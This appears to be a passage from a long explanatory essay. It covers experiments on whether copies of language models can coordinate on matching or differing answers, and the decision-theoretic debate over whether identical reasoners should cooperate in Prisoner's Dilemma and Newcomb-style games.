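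The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet from Anthropic, GPT-4o and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B from Google, and nine open models from DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. Later experiments cover some of the newer generations. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer, averaged over the questions.

| Players | Picking | Matching | Differing |
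|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two instances of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Two instances of one model matched more than twice as often as two people did. But when they had to differ, they failed 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Two different models agreed less often under every instruction, which made them worse at matching and better at differing.

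The 58 per cent for picking measures baseline likeness, or how often instances agree when they have no reason to. Strategic adjustment is the change from that baseline when agreement is rewarded or penalised. Here agreement rose by 14 points when it was rewarded and fell by 31 points when it was penalised. Ballestero and colleagues call baseline likeness "primary monoculture" and strategic adjustment "strategic monoculture".

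Models beyond these 16 also give similar answers at baseline. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models from more than twenty developers to name one thing in each of 96 categories. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of responses. Asked just to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. Their answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

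### Shared bias or reasoning about the partner

Models trained on similar text might give the same answers without considering each other at all. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, five models from different companies tried to match one another on 75 prompts. All five answered "7" to "A number between 1 and 10" and "pond" to "A minor lake". A reader objected that this looked like "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". The author replied that Claude's written reasoning mentioned looking for a Schelling point, although the instructions hadn't used the term. But the author agreed that it would be useful to compare these answers with those of models that had no reason to match.

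The picking condition in the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues provides that comparison, and it supports much of the objection. Instances already agreed 58 per cent of the time when picking, so they needed little strategy to reach 72 per cent when matching. Gemma 3 27B is an extreme case, with instances that agreed 92 per cent of the time when picking, 92 per cent when matching and 93 per cent when told to differ. It had the best matching score of the 16 models, yet it barely responded to the instructions. Three other models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, matched less often when trying to match than when just picking.

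The other 12 models matched more often when they tried to. For one DeepSeek model, agreement rose from 37 to 74 per cent. The average effect of trying to match is probably larger than 14 points, because the models were told to think thoroughly when matching but not when picking. When the researchers added this instruction to the picking task for the 14 models still available, agreement fell from 57 to 45 per cent. So some of the fall in agreement among models trying to differ came from thinking more.

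The models also changed which answers they gave. If they had repeated their habitual answers, the most common answer would have been the same for picking and matching.

| Question | Models picking | Models matching | People matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive number | 7 (37%) | 1 (79%) | 2 (33%) |
| Letter | A (27%) | E (50%) | A (73%) |
| City | Tokyo (45%) | Paris (53%) | New York (50%) |
| Shape | Triangle (38%) | Circle (63%) | Square (49%) |
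| Month | January (23%) | January (51%) | November (36%) |

Only 6 per cent of the models' picks were the number 1, and only 8 per cent were the letter E. As with 1, a simple rule leads to E, the most common letter in English text, so both answers look like Schelling salience. Agreement on E was incomplete, since another 46 per cent of the matching answers were A. The people's answers reflect what they shared. They were all in the United States and took part on 24 November, and the date probably explains why so many chose November. The models' instructions didn't mention a date.

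The models' written reasoning changed even more than their answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified each piece of reasoning without being told which instruction the model had received. Reasoning about what a partner would think of, or about which answer would make a good meeting point, was 68 percentage points more common in matching than in picking. When models had to differ, they mostly wrote about choosing something obscure.

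This is weaker evidence than the change in answers. The instructions mention a partner and a reward, so a model might write about strategy even if the strategy doesn't affect its answer. Models that described a sensible plan for differing still often gave the same answer. So the objection is right about most of the agreement, but it can't explain why the answer 1 went from rare to usual.

### Why the models fail to differ

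Most of the models could list close to 100 valid answers to any question that had that many, so they had not run out of answers. When the researchers then asked each model to choose at random from its own list, two instances agreed 12 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when the same models were trying to differ. That is still well above the 2 per cent or so expected from uniform random draws from lists of that length.

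Mixing the two methods worked best. When one instance chose at random from a list and the other tried to differ in the usual way, they agreed only 4 per cent of the time, as rarely as two people did. Both the randomness and the difference in instructions helped.

Models that try to avoid the obvious answer tend to avoid it in the same way. When they had to name different shapes from each other, a fifth of their answers were "pentagon", which was otherwise not among their five most common picks. Parikh found that even without any reward for differing, models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice.

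Raising the temperature makes answers more varied under every instruction, so it helps models differ but makes them worse at matching. Ballestero and colleagues tested ten models at the highest and lowest temperature settings, and at both, the models were still better than people at matching and worse at differing.

Another way to make copies less alike is to give them different personas. The researchers wrote 50 personas using the age, gender, ethnicity, education and occupation of people in the experiment, and told the models to answer as those people would. This brought the models' agreement rates closer to the human rates, but the models were still worse than people at differing. On average across all pairs of models, the personas made matching worse and did not improve differing.

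Telling a model that its partner was using an identical copy of it had little effect. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when the models had to match and fell by 2 points when they had to differ. The models wrote more about randomising when they had to differ from a copy, which is the right approach, but they rarely did it well. In the signalling game that Hayler and colleagues studied, similar information made some models do worse.

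A tendency to make the same choice can lead to worse results. In the hiring example, if two firms' programs both choose CVs, 69 per cent of hires are highly productive, compared with 73 per cent if the programs read different documents. Choosing at random would raise the figure only to 71 per cent on average, because with two options the programs would still make the same choice half the time. To reach 73 per cent every time, the programs need some difference between them that determines which documents each one reads.

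### Saturday night, Florida and money

Even when models match each other well, the options that are salient to them may differ from those that are salient to people. Aharon and colleagues tested this with the multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They tested more than 20 models, but their main analysis covers seven open ones: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

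The researchers multiplied the coordination index by the number of options, so random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. With all seven models pooled, they agreed more than people did when picking. When trying to match, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

Some of the worst failures involved everyday cultural knowledge. Given a choice of Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening, people who were trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Given five kinds of prize, people chose money and scored 4.33. The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored when picking without trying to match.

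Other questions had several possible focal points. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, which is famous for its beaches and theme parks. The models tended to choose whichever place came first in the list, although the order was random. When the researchers told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one in Canada. This raised the models' score to 2.86, close to the people's 2.88, but a model that chose Ontario would not have matched a person who chose Florida.

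When the researchers set gpt-oss to reason longer, its scores didn't improve and sometimes fell. It often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option anyway. Longer reasoning can also turn up too many grounds for a choice. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people guessing a partner's choice favoured 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Every option is unique under some description, so thinking of more descriptions doesn't help a model predict which one its partner will use. Theories of frames try to solve this problem.

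Hayler and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in their signalling game. More reasoning led Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini to imagine shared conventions more often, but led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to take the safe option more often. In another of their games, models wrote programs to choose between a lever that paid slightly more (1.01) and one marked with a big red arrow. The models could have coordinated by all using either clue, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

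A short instruction helped more than extra reasoning. In their "culture" prompt, Aharon and colleagues told the model that it was from Nottingham or Amsterdam and that its partner was a human from the same place, then asked for the option that people from there would like. With this prompt, the models almost always chose Saturday night on the question about times of the week and scored 4.74. The next table gives average matching scores, with answers pooled within each model family.

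| Questions | People | Llama | Llama, "culture" | Qwen | Qwen, "culture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

These scores measure how well models of one family match each other, and even the ordinary prompt gave results close to or above the human ones. Matching people is harder. On the Nottingham questions, mixing answers from people and gpt-oss-120B gave a score 0.87 lower than for people alone, or 0.49 lower with the culture prompt. The culture prompt also led the model to local facts that few people would think of. With high reasoning, for example, it often chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year.

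Models did better with people in the Bargaining Table, a game in which the focal point is easier to find. Two players sit at different squares on a nine-by-nine board scattered with discs of different values. Each player separately decides who should get each disc. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. Each player would like more discs, but a player who claims all of them loses value in disputes.

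One obvious way to divide the discs is to give each one to the nearer player. When one player followed this rule with a human partner, the pair earned about 66 points in total, compared with 51 for two people and 26 when one player claimed everything. When a language model played with a human partner instead, the pair earned about 61. The larger gpt-oss model avoided disputes better than the smaller one, but longer reasoning again made no clear difference.

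### Newer models and the use of roles

Some newer models do well even when they have to differ from a copy. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that their partner was running the same model and had them play one-round games with two to ten options. Eleven were small open models, and the other two were Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. A score of 1 meant the best joint outcome, 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium, and −1 the worst possible outcome.

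Most models scored above 0 when they had to match. The open models found divergence games hardest, and three versions of Gemma scored below −0.5 because their instances kept making the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. In a simple divergence game, identical players who randomize independently can't do better than 0, the score for mixing evenly, so 0.86 suggests that the two instances had found some difference between them. The experimenters ran them as Player 1 and Player 2, and those numbers may have provided the difference. If so, the result is better evidence that the model can use assigned roles than that it can diverge without them.

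Weaker models may need help to use a role. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, had two instances of one model collect eight balls in at most ten steps, choosing at the same time without messages. In one version, an instance got a ball only if the other chose a different one. At temperature 0, the pair never finished, even when one instance was called Leader and the other Follower. The titles distinguished the instances but didn't specify which balls each should take. Each time they chose the same ball, both changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

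In the other version, both instances had to choose the same ball. Raising the temperature helped pairs that had to differ but hurt pairs that had to match, as in the 12-question experiment. Instances asked to predict their partner's choice were right more than 90 per cent of the time when the two had to match, but only about 30 per cent of the time when they had to differ.

Yuan and colleagues had each instance work out whether a target needed one agent or both, divide the work for the whole team, and take the share assigned to its role. The success rate was 99.6 per cent across three settings with a mix of both kinds of target, compared with 71.1 per cent for instances that tried to predict each other. These teams had several steps to recover from a collision, but players in a one-round game must agree on the division at the first attempt.

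## The argument that identical reasoners should cooperate

Agents that reason alike can easily make the same choice but have trouble making different ones. The Prisoner's Dilemma poses another kind of problem. Both players can see that they would get 2 each by cooperating and only 1 each by defecting, so they don't need a focal point to find the outcome they want. But each also gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. Some writers have argued that rational players who know they reason alike should still cooperate.

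### The argument in six steps

Arguments of this kind go back at least to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s (Senci and Tohmé, *Similarity as an Extension of Symmetry and its Application to Superrationality*, 2021). The best-known version is Hofstadter's, which he first published in a 1983 column and included in *Metamagical Themas* (1985).

1. Both players are rational, and both know this.
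2. Rationality fixes one answer to the question of what to do.
3. The game looks the same from both sides, so both players will choose alike.
4. Only two outcomes can therefore occur: both cooperate or both defect.
5. Each player gets more if both cooperate.
6. Each player should therefore cooperate.

Hofstadter supports the idea that rationality determines a single answer by comparing the players to a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in distant counties who are both dividing 507 by 13. Neither can influence the other, but a child who works out that the answer is 39 can be sure that the other will write 39 too. He holds that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, since otherwise its conclusion would be a matter of taste. Any valid argument for defecting or for cooperating would therefore convince both players.

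Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, count on each other to be rational, count on each other to count on it, and so on. This resembles common knowledge of rationality, which in standard theory leads both players to defect. Superrational players, however, ignore the outcomes in which one cooperates and the other defects, and consider only which choice would be best if everyone made it.

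He thinks the argument holds even if the other players have already sealed their answers in envelopes. A pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 now thinks her classmates wrote 39 too, but she doesn't think her correction changed the answers in their envelopes. In the same way, a player who changes her mind and decides to cooperate should conclude that the others also decided to cooperate, although she had no effect on them.

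### Hofstadter's trial

Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends. Each had to choose whether to cooperate or defect, without consulting anyone, and the choice counted as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Everyone would earn $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told his friends to make as much money for themselves as they could, and he expected most of them to cooperate.

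Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter complained that the cooperators he heard from had the wrong reasons. One flipped a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to list him as a defector. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be swindled, like the buyer of the Brooklyn Bridge, than swindle someone else. Sidney Nagel, who defected, had lost sleep looking for a way to justify cooperating but concluded that his choice would not affect anyone else's.

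These results are weak evidence about whether the argument is sound, because the argument concerns players who can count on each other to be superrational. Hofstadter's friends could not count on this, and he later wished that his letter had stressed how rational they all were. If any one of the fourteen defectors had cooperated while the others chose as they did, that player would have earned $18 instead of $43.

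### The Platonia dilemma

The six steps leave out a possibility raised by the friend who flipped a coin, that players who reason alike might settle on the same probabilities rather than the same act. If two players each cooperate with probability *p*, and the payoffs are those of Hofstadter's trial, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars. This rises from $1 when *p* is 0 to $3 when *p* is 1, so they do best by cooperating with certainty.

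But the answer depends on the payoffs. If a defector got $10 from a cooperator instead of $5, each player would expect 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which peaks at about $3.67 when *p* is 2/3. Superrational players would then defect a third of the time. They would defect some of the time whenever a defector and a cooperator together earn more than two cooperators do. Gold and Colman's definition of the Prisoner's Dilemma rules out such payoffs.

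Random choice matters most when the players need to do different things. In the Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to anyone who replies, provided exactly one of them does. The twenty don't know who the others are and aren't allowed to share the prize. If they are all certain to do the same thing, either all of them reply or none do, and nobody gets the money.

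Suppose that each replies with probability *p*. Any of the twenty could be the one who replies while the other nineteen stay silent, so the chance that exactly one replies is

20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹.

If each thinker replies with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one replies is greatest when 1 − *p* = 19*p*, which gives *p* = 1/20. Each thinker should therefore roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular number comes up. The probability that exactly one replies is then (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38 per cent, and each has a chance of just under 2 per cent of winning the billion. As the number of thinkers grows, the chance that someone wins falls towards 1/*e*, a little under 37 per cent.

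Hofstadter reports that many people object to this plan. A thinker whose roll requires her to stay silent is certain to win nothing if she does, so they think she may as well reply. If the other nineteen followed the plan, she would win 38 per cent of the time. Hofstadter answers that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. That fairly describes what following the plan requires, but it gives her no reason to follow it if she thinks the other replies don't depend on hers. She is tempted to reply just as a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is tempted to defect.

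### Whether rationality fixes one answer

Rationality often seems to allow several answers. In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) call an action superrationally justifiable if no player would do better if everyone chose the same alternative. In the number game, all 100 numbers meet this condition. Two players who each pick a justifiable number may therefore pick different ones, and Tohmé and Viglizzo conclude that players can count on converging only if just one action is justifiable.

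In the divergence game, two players who choose the same option get nothing, so neither option helps identical reasoners, though both are justifiable. Their best common strategy is to randomise evenly, which still earns them less on average than the two pure Nash equilibria, where they choose differently.

The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't have this problem, because cooperating is the only justifiable action. But a person can accept that there is only one rational answer and still think that it is to defect. Senci and Tohmé describe superrationality as a radical form of a doctrine they credit to Harsanyi, which holds that players with common knowledge of rationality all reason in the same uniquely rational way. Yet Harsanyi's own analysis of the Prisoner's Dilemma ended in mutual defection. If he was right, rational players will choose alike, but they will always defect, even though they would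 prefer mutual cooperation.

The comparison with long division supports the claim that the players will choose alike, but it does not help to decide between the two answers. Hofstadter's players settle on cooperating because everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, whereas no child settles on 39 for that kind of reason. Hofstadter concedes that telling the players to "take your pick" is misleading, since they are supposed to work out an answer rather than choose one.

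The argument does not need these claims about rationality if the players are exact copies that follow a deterministic procedure, because they will choose alike even if both are irrational. The question is then whether Ann should cooperate because she knows Bob will do whatever she does.

### The fallacy of the twins

Suppose Ann is sure that she and Bob will choose alike, and that both are in fact going to cooperate. It doesn't follow that Bob would have defected if she had. The economist Ken Binmore calls this inference the fallacy of the twins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) cites his long 1994 rebuttal of the symmetry argument.

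Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains the objection by separating what a player believes could happen from what is causally possible. Ann may be certain that she and Bob will choose alike, but a mismatch is still causally possible because nothing stops her from defecting while he cooperates. According to the objection, she has to consider what each of her acts would bring about, including those she is sure she won't perform. If Bob is going to cooperate, defecting would give her a payoff of 3.

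A driver who never runs red lights can be certain, before she looks up, that if she drives through the next light, it will be green. She would be foolish to think that driving through would make it green. A defender of cooperation could answer that her record covers only the times when she looked first, so she couldn't rely on it if she drove on without looking. But an exact copy of Ann will make the same choice as Ann no matter how she decides.

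Hofstadter's own defence uses a story about two friends with the same taste in music. One wants to hear concert A but would like her friend Jane to go to concert B and report on it. The more alike their tastes are, the more useful Jane's report would be, but the less likely she is to choose B. Similarly, a player who defects in the hope that a like-minded partner will cooperate is relying on a difference she has no reason to expect. This is a good reply to someone who hopes to exploit her partner, but the case for defecting doesn't depend on that hope. If Ann expects Bob to defect, she still gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating.

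Bonanno doubts that the dispute is about rationality in the narrow sense, in which a choice is rational if it is the best one given the player's preferences and beliefs. If Ann believes that Bob will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, cooperating is rational by this definition, so her critics have to find fault with her beliefs. Those beliefs are logically coherent, and the critics can exclude them only by adding a requirement that Ann expect the same choice from Bob whichever act she imagines performing. The usual definition of rationality in game theory includes this requirement, and the dominance argument depends on it.

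The requirement is reasonable when Ann knows that her choice has no effect on Bob's. If Bob were a computer that received her choice as input and copied it, she would have good reason to cooperate, and nobody would call that a fallacy. A twin who decides separately is harder to classify. Bonanno reports that in 1999 the philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green asked whether the laws of nature could require two players to make the same choice even though neither choice causes the other. They thought the idea might be coherent, by analogy with pairs of particles in quantum mechanics, but allowed that this reading was open to dispute.

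Senci and Tohmé raise a different worry, that superrational players cannot even consider "what if I alone had defected?", because they would then see the advantages of defecting. They suggest that such players are "puppets of reason" and arguably lack agency, since they can't do otherwise.

### A replica in the next cell

David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, connected the dispute to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick had popularized ten years earlier. A person sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

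Lewis rewrote the Prisoner's Dilemma to show its resemblance to Newcomb's problem. Each prisoner can take $1,000 or leave it, and receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other prisoner leaves theirs.

| Lewis's version | Bob: Leave | Bob: Take |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Leave | $1,000,000, $1,000,000 | $0, $1,001,000 |
| Ann: Take | $1,001,000, $0 | $1,000, $1,000 |

Ann's choice has no effect on whether she gets the million, just as in Newcomb's problem. Her million depends on Bob's choice instead of a prediction, but Lewis argued that this makes no difference. A good way to predict what Ann will do is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica is Bob, who is in the same position. The Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore two Newcomb problems side by side, in which each prisoner serves as the predictor for the other.

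In a twin Prisoner's Dilemma, Bob is an exact copy of Ann and the prediction is perfect, but the puzzle also arises with very poor replicas. Let *q* be the match probability, the chance that Bob makes the same choice as Ann, whichever it is. If she takes her own choice as evidence about his, she expects *q* × $1,000,000 from leaving the thousand and (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from taking it. Leaving it is better if *q* is above 0.5005, so Bob needs to be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. Lewis concluded that Newcomb problems are common in real life, because Prisoner's Dilemmas are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Susan Hurley and José Bermúdez think Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma differ in important ways.

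Lewis himself would take the thousand, no matter how alike the prisoners were or how certain they were of deciding alike. Ann's choice does not affect whether Bob takes his thousand, so she ends up $1,000 richer by taking hers.

### Causal, evidential and functional decision theory

Lewis's reasoning follows causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it would cause. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, let *p* be the probability that Bob cooperates. Ann can't affect it, so she uses the same *p* for both of her options. She expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever *p* is, so she doesn't need to know anything about Bob.

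Evidential decision theory judges an act by what one should expect given that one does it. Ann therefore uses one probability for each act:

cooperating: 2 × P(Bob cooperates, given that Ann does)

defecting: 3 × P(Bob cooperates, given that Ann defects) + 1 × P(Bob defects, given that Ann does)

If Bob is an exact copy with a deterministic procedure, her expected payoffs using conditional probabilities are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so she should cooperate. Evidential and causal decision theory both tell her to maximise her expected payoff. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that replacing the conditional probabilities with causal ones changes the recommendation from cooperating to defecting.

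Hofstadter's trial suggests why someone might treat her own choice as evidence. His first seven replies came from five defectors and two cooperators, which pointed to a final count of about 14 defectors and 6 cooperators, and he got that result. The early replies were evidence about the rest, without causing them, because people under the same pressures tend to behave alike. Hofstadter then asked how much a person can learn from her own choice about everyone else's. A causal theorist can agree that she learns something, but denies that this gives her a reason to choose one way, because her choice won't change what the others do.

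Evidential theorists can also point out that two evidential reasoners who are copies of each other get 2 each, while two such causal reasoners get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that the comparison is unfair, because the evidential reasoner played against a cooperator and the causal reasoner against a defector. Against the partner she actually had, they say, each would have got 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. This reply is correct as far as it goes, but it will not satisfy someone deciding which kind of reasoner to build for encounters with its own copies.

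Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, also favours cooperating, but for a different reason. Ann treats her decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best results. Bob runs the same procedure on the same information, so if its output is "cooperate", both of them cooperate. She therefore compares the 2 she gets if both cooperate with the 1 she gets if both defect. Similarly, two working calculators have no effect on each other, but if one shows 4 for 2 + 2, so will the other. The calculator example is close to Hofstadter's comparison with long division.

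The functional and evidential theories can disagree when two agents' choices are correlated for some other reason. Suppose that Bob is a simple machine that cooperates if it detects a certain gene in Ann, and that people with the gene cooperate more often than people without it. If Ann doesn't know whether she has the gene, her cooperating would be evidence that she has it, and therefore that the machine will cooperate. An evidential reasoner may count this in favour of cooperating. A functional reasoner ignores this evidence, because the machine neither runs her decision procedure nor predicts its output.

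Functional decision theory requires reasoning from an impossible supposition, and philosophers have no agreed account of how to do that. If Ann's procedure in fact leads to "cooperate", she has to consider what would happen if the same procedure, on the same information, led to "defect", which is as impossible as a correct calculator showing 5 for 2 + 2. The answer seems clear enough for exact copies, since both outputs change together. It is much less clear when the other player's procedure only resembles Ann's.

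### The tickle defence

Some defenders of evidential decision theory have argued that it leads to defection after all, because Ann's choice stops being evidence once she knows her own reasons. They first made this argument in reply to cases like this one. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smokers then get cancer more often, so a person's lighting a cigarette is evidence that she will get cancer. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that a person who enjoys smoking should abstain, even though abstaining would not protect her.

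According to the tickle defence, the theory does not imply this. The gene leads people to smoke by giving them a desire, or "tickle", which they can notice. Someone who has noticed it already has evidence that she has the gene. Among people who feel the same desire, smokers are no more likely to have the gene than non-smokers, so she may as well smoke.

The same reasoning can apply to two players who are alike. Suppose Ann and her brother Bob play Lewis's version of the game. Half of all families raise trusting children, who leave the thousand dollars 80 per cent of the time, and the other half raise wary children, who leave it 20 per cent of the time. Apart from their shared upbringing, they decide independently. The table shows what Ann expects if she treats her choice as evidence.

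| What Ann knows about herself | Chance that Bob leaves his $1,000 | Value of leaving hers | Value of taking hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% if she leaves hers, 32% if she takes it | $680,000 | $321,000 |
| She is trusting | 80% either way | $800,000 | $801,000 |

If Ann doesn't know which kind of person she is, leaving the money suggests that she is trusting, and therefore that Bob is too. Once she knows, she learns nothing more about him from her choice. She should then take the thousand, as causal decision theory recommends.

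One reply is that people seldom know their own reasons well enough for this to work. There is a stronger reply for exact copies. Upbringing explains all of the correlation between Ann's choice and her brother's, so once she knows about it, her choice is no longer evidence of his. If Bob is her exact copy, Ann could know every belief, desire and inclination they both started with, and he would still be certain to do as she does, because their deliberations are identical from start to finish. Her choice could stop being evidence of his only if she already knew how her deliberation would end.

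She may not be able to know that while she is still deciding. Bonanno lists several philosophers who hold that a person can't predict her own choice while deliberating about it, including Isaac Levi, who wrote that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Similarly, Gilboa concludes from the case of identical players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, that formal theories of decision should not assume that a player knows her own choice. If this is right, the tickle defence can't remove the evidence that a deterministic copy's choice provides.

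The reply doesn't work for copies that randomise independently. If Ann knows that she and Bob will each cooperate with probability 0.6, she learns nothing about his draw from seeing her own. Her evidence about Bob is the probability she chooses. The same is true in the Platonia dilemma, where a thinker who replies despite a bad roll has abandoned her planned strategy for a different one.

### Predicting the other and treating one's choice as evidence

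Ann can use her similarity to Bob to predict his choice without treating her own choice as evidence of his. One of Hofstadter's friends, Scott Buresh, did this in the trial. He noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time and assumed that he was typical, so he expected six or seven of the twenty to cooperate, and six did. He worked out that he would earn more by defecting, so he defected. Any other forecast would have led him to the same decision, because if *k* of the other nineteen cooperate, a defector earns *k* + 19 dollars more than a cooperator.

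In a matching game, the players need only a forecast of this kind. If Ann thinks of 37 and knows that Bob thinks as she does, she has good reason to believe that he thought of it too. Her evidence is a thought she has already had, so a causal theorist can use it too. It also gives her a reason to think one option more likely than the others, which Sally lacked in Gilbert's story. If both players lean towards 37, each has reason to name it, and neither has to assume that their own choice reveals or determines the other's.

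Hi-Lo falls between the matching game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, uses the term "Hofstadter equilibrium" for the best outcome in which everyone makes the same choice. This outcome is mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and matching on High in Hi-Lo, but only the second is a Nash equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, a causal reasoner who expects her copy to choose High therefore does best by choosing High too.

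But she can't conclude that Bob will choose High just from knowing that he is a copy. High is the better choice only if he is more than 1/3 likely to choose it. Suppose she estimates that probability from her own leaning. If she leans towards High with probability 0.5, she will expect the same of Bob and choose High. If she leans towards it with probability 0.2, perhaps because they have always played Low before, she will choose Low. Bob will do the same in each case, so they are sure to match, but they may both choose Low. If she instead treats her choice as evidence of his, she compares a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1 and chooses High.

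The table compares the two uses of likeness for exact copies that share labels and settle on a definite act.

| Game | Likeness used only to predict | Own choice treated as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Matching game | Both choose the option they lean towards | Both choose the same option, and either will do |
| Hi-Lo | Both choose High or both choose Low, depending on how they lean | Both choose High |
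| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate |

In a larger game, much can depend on the players' leanings. Wolf, a mathematician and one of the friends who had defected in the trial, invented the game while arguing with Hofstadter. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes their button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. As in Hi-Lo, the best common choice is an equilibrium, and Hofstadter thought it obvious that everyone should hold back. Wolf said he would push even if all the other players were logicians.

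Hofstadter saw that likeness could also work against the players. Someone who wavers slightly may realise that the others are probably wavering too. Somebody is then more likely to push, which gives her more reason to push herself. He called this "reverberant doubt" and thought the slightest doubt could set it off. But with these payoffs, a small chance that others will push doesn't make pushing the better choice. If each of the other nineteen independently pushes with probability 5 per cent, they all hold back 38 per cent of the time, and holding back is worth $377 on average, compared with $100 for pushing. Pushing becomes the better choice only when that probability rises above about 11 per cent. Someone who took her own choice as conclusive evidence of everyone else's would have no such doubts, because she would be comparing $1,000 with $100.

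## Equilibrium when one choice is evidence about another

Equilibrium concepts are meant to identify which combinations of choices would be stable if Bob reasoned the same way as Ann, whereas decision theories only recommend a choice for Ann. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing her choice while the other player's choice stays fixed, so the definition treats the two choices as independent. Several other equilibrium concepts drop that assumption, and whether cooperation is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on which assumption replaces it.

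### A shared signal

The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Before the game, a device draws a pair of messages at random and privately sends one to each player. Both players know how likely each pair is. Their strategies form a correlated equilibrium if neither player, after seeing her message, can do better by changing her strategy.

Such a device solves the divergence game. It tosses a coin and tells Ann to choose A and Bob to choose B if the coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Neither player gains by disobeying, and they win every time, whereas identical players who randomise independently win half the time.

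In the Prisoner's Dilemma the device can't produce cooperation. Suppose it tells both players to cooperate 90 per cent of the time and tells both to defect otherwise. When Ann's message is "cooperate", she knows that Bob has the same message, so she expects 2 if she obeys and 3 if she doesn't. Any other device also fails, because defecting earns Ann 1 more whatever Bob does. Mutual defection is therefore the only correlated equilibrium. Although the signal correlates the players' choices, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a player who considers disobeying doesn't expect this to change what the other player does.

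### Dependency equilibrium

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed dependency equilibrium in 2003, and developed it in 2007, to make cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rational. He starts from a joint probability distribution over the outcomes, in which the two players' choices may depend on each other. As in evidential decision theory, an act's conditional payoff is what a player should expect given that she does it. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for both players, every act with a positive probability has the highest conditional payoff. If a player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, the two acts must therefore have equal conditional payoffs. The Prisoner's Dilemma has many dependency equilibria.

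| Both cooperate | Only Ann cooperates | Only Bob cooperates | Both defect | Expected payoff from either act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8% | 8% | 72% | 1.2 |
| 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 1.5 |
| 72% | 8% | 8% | 12% | 1.8 |

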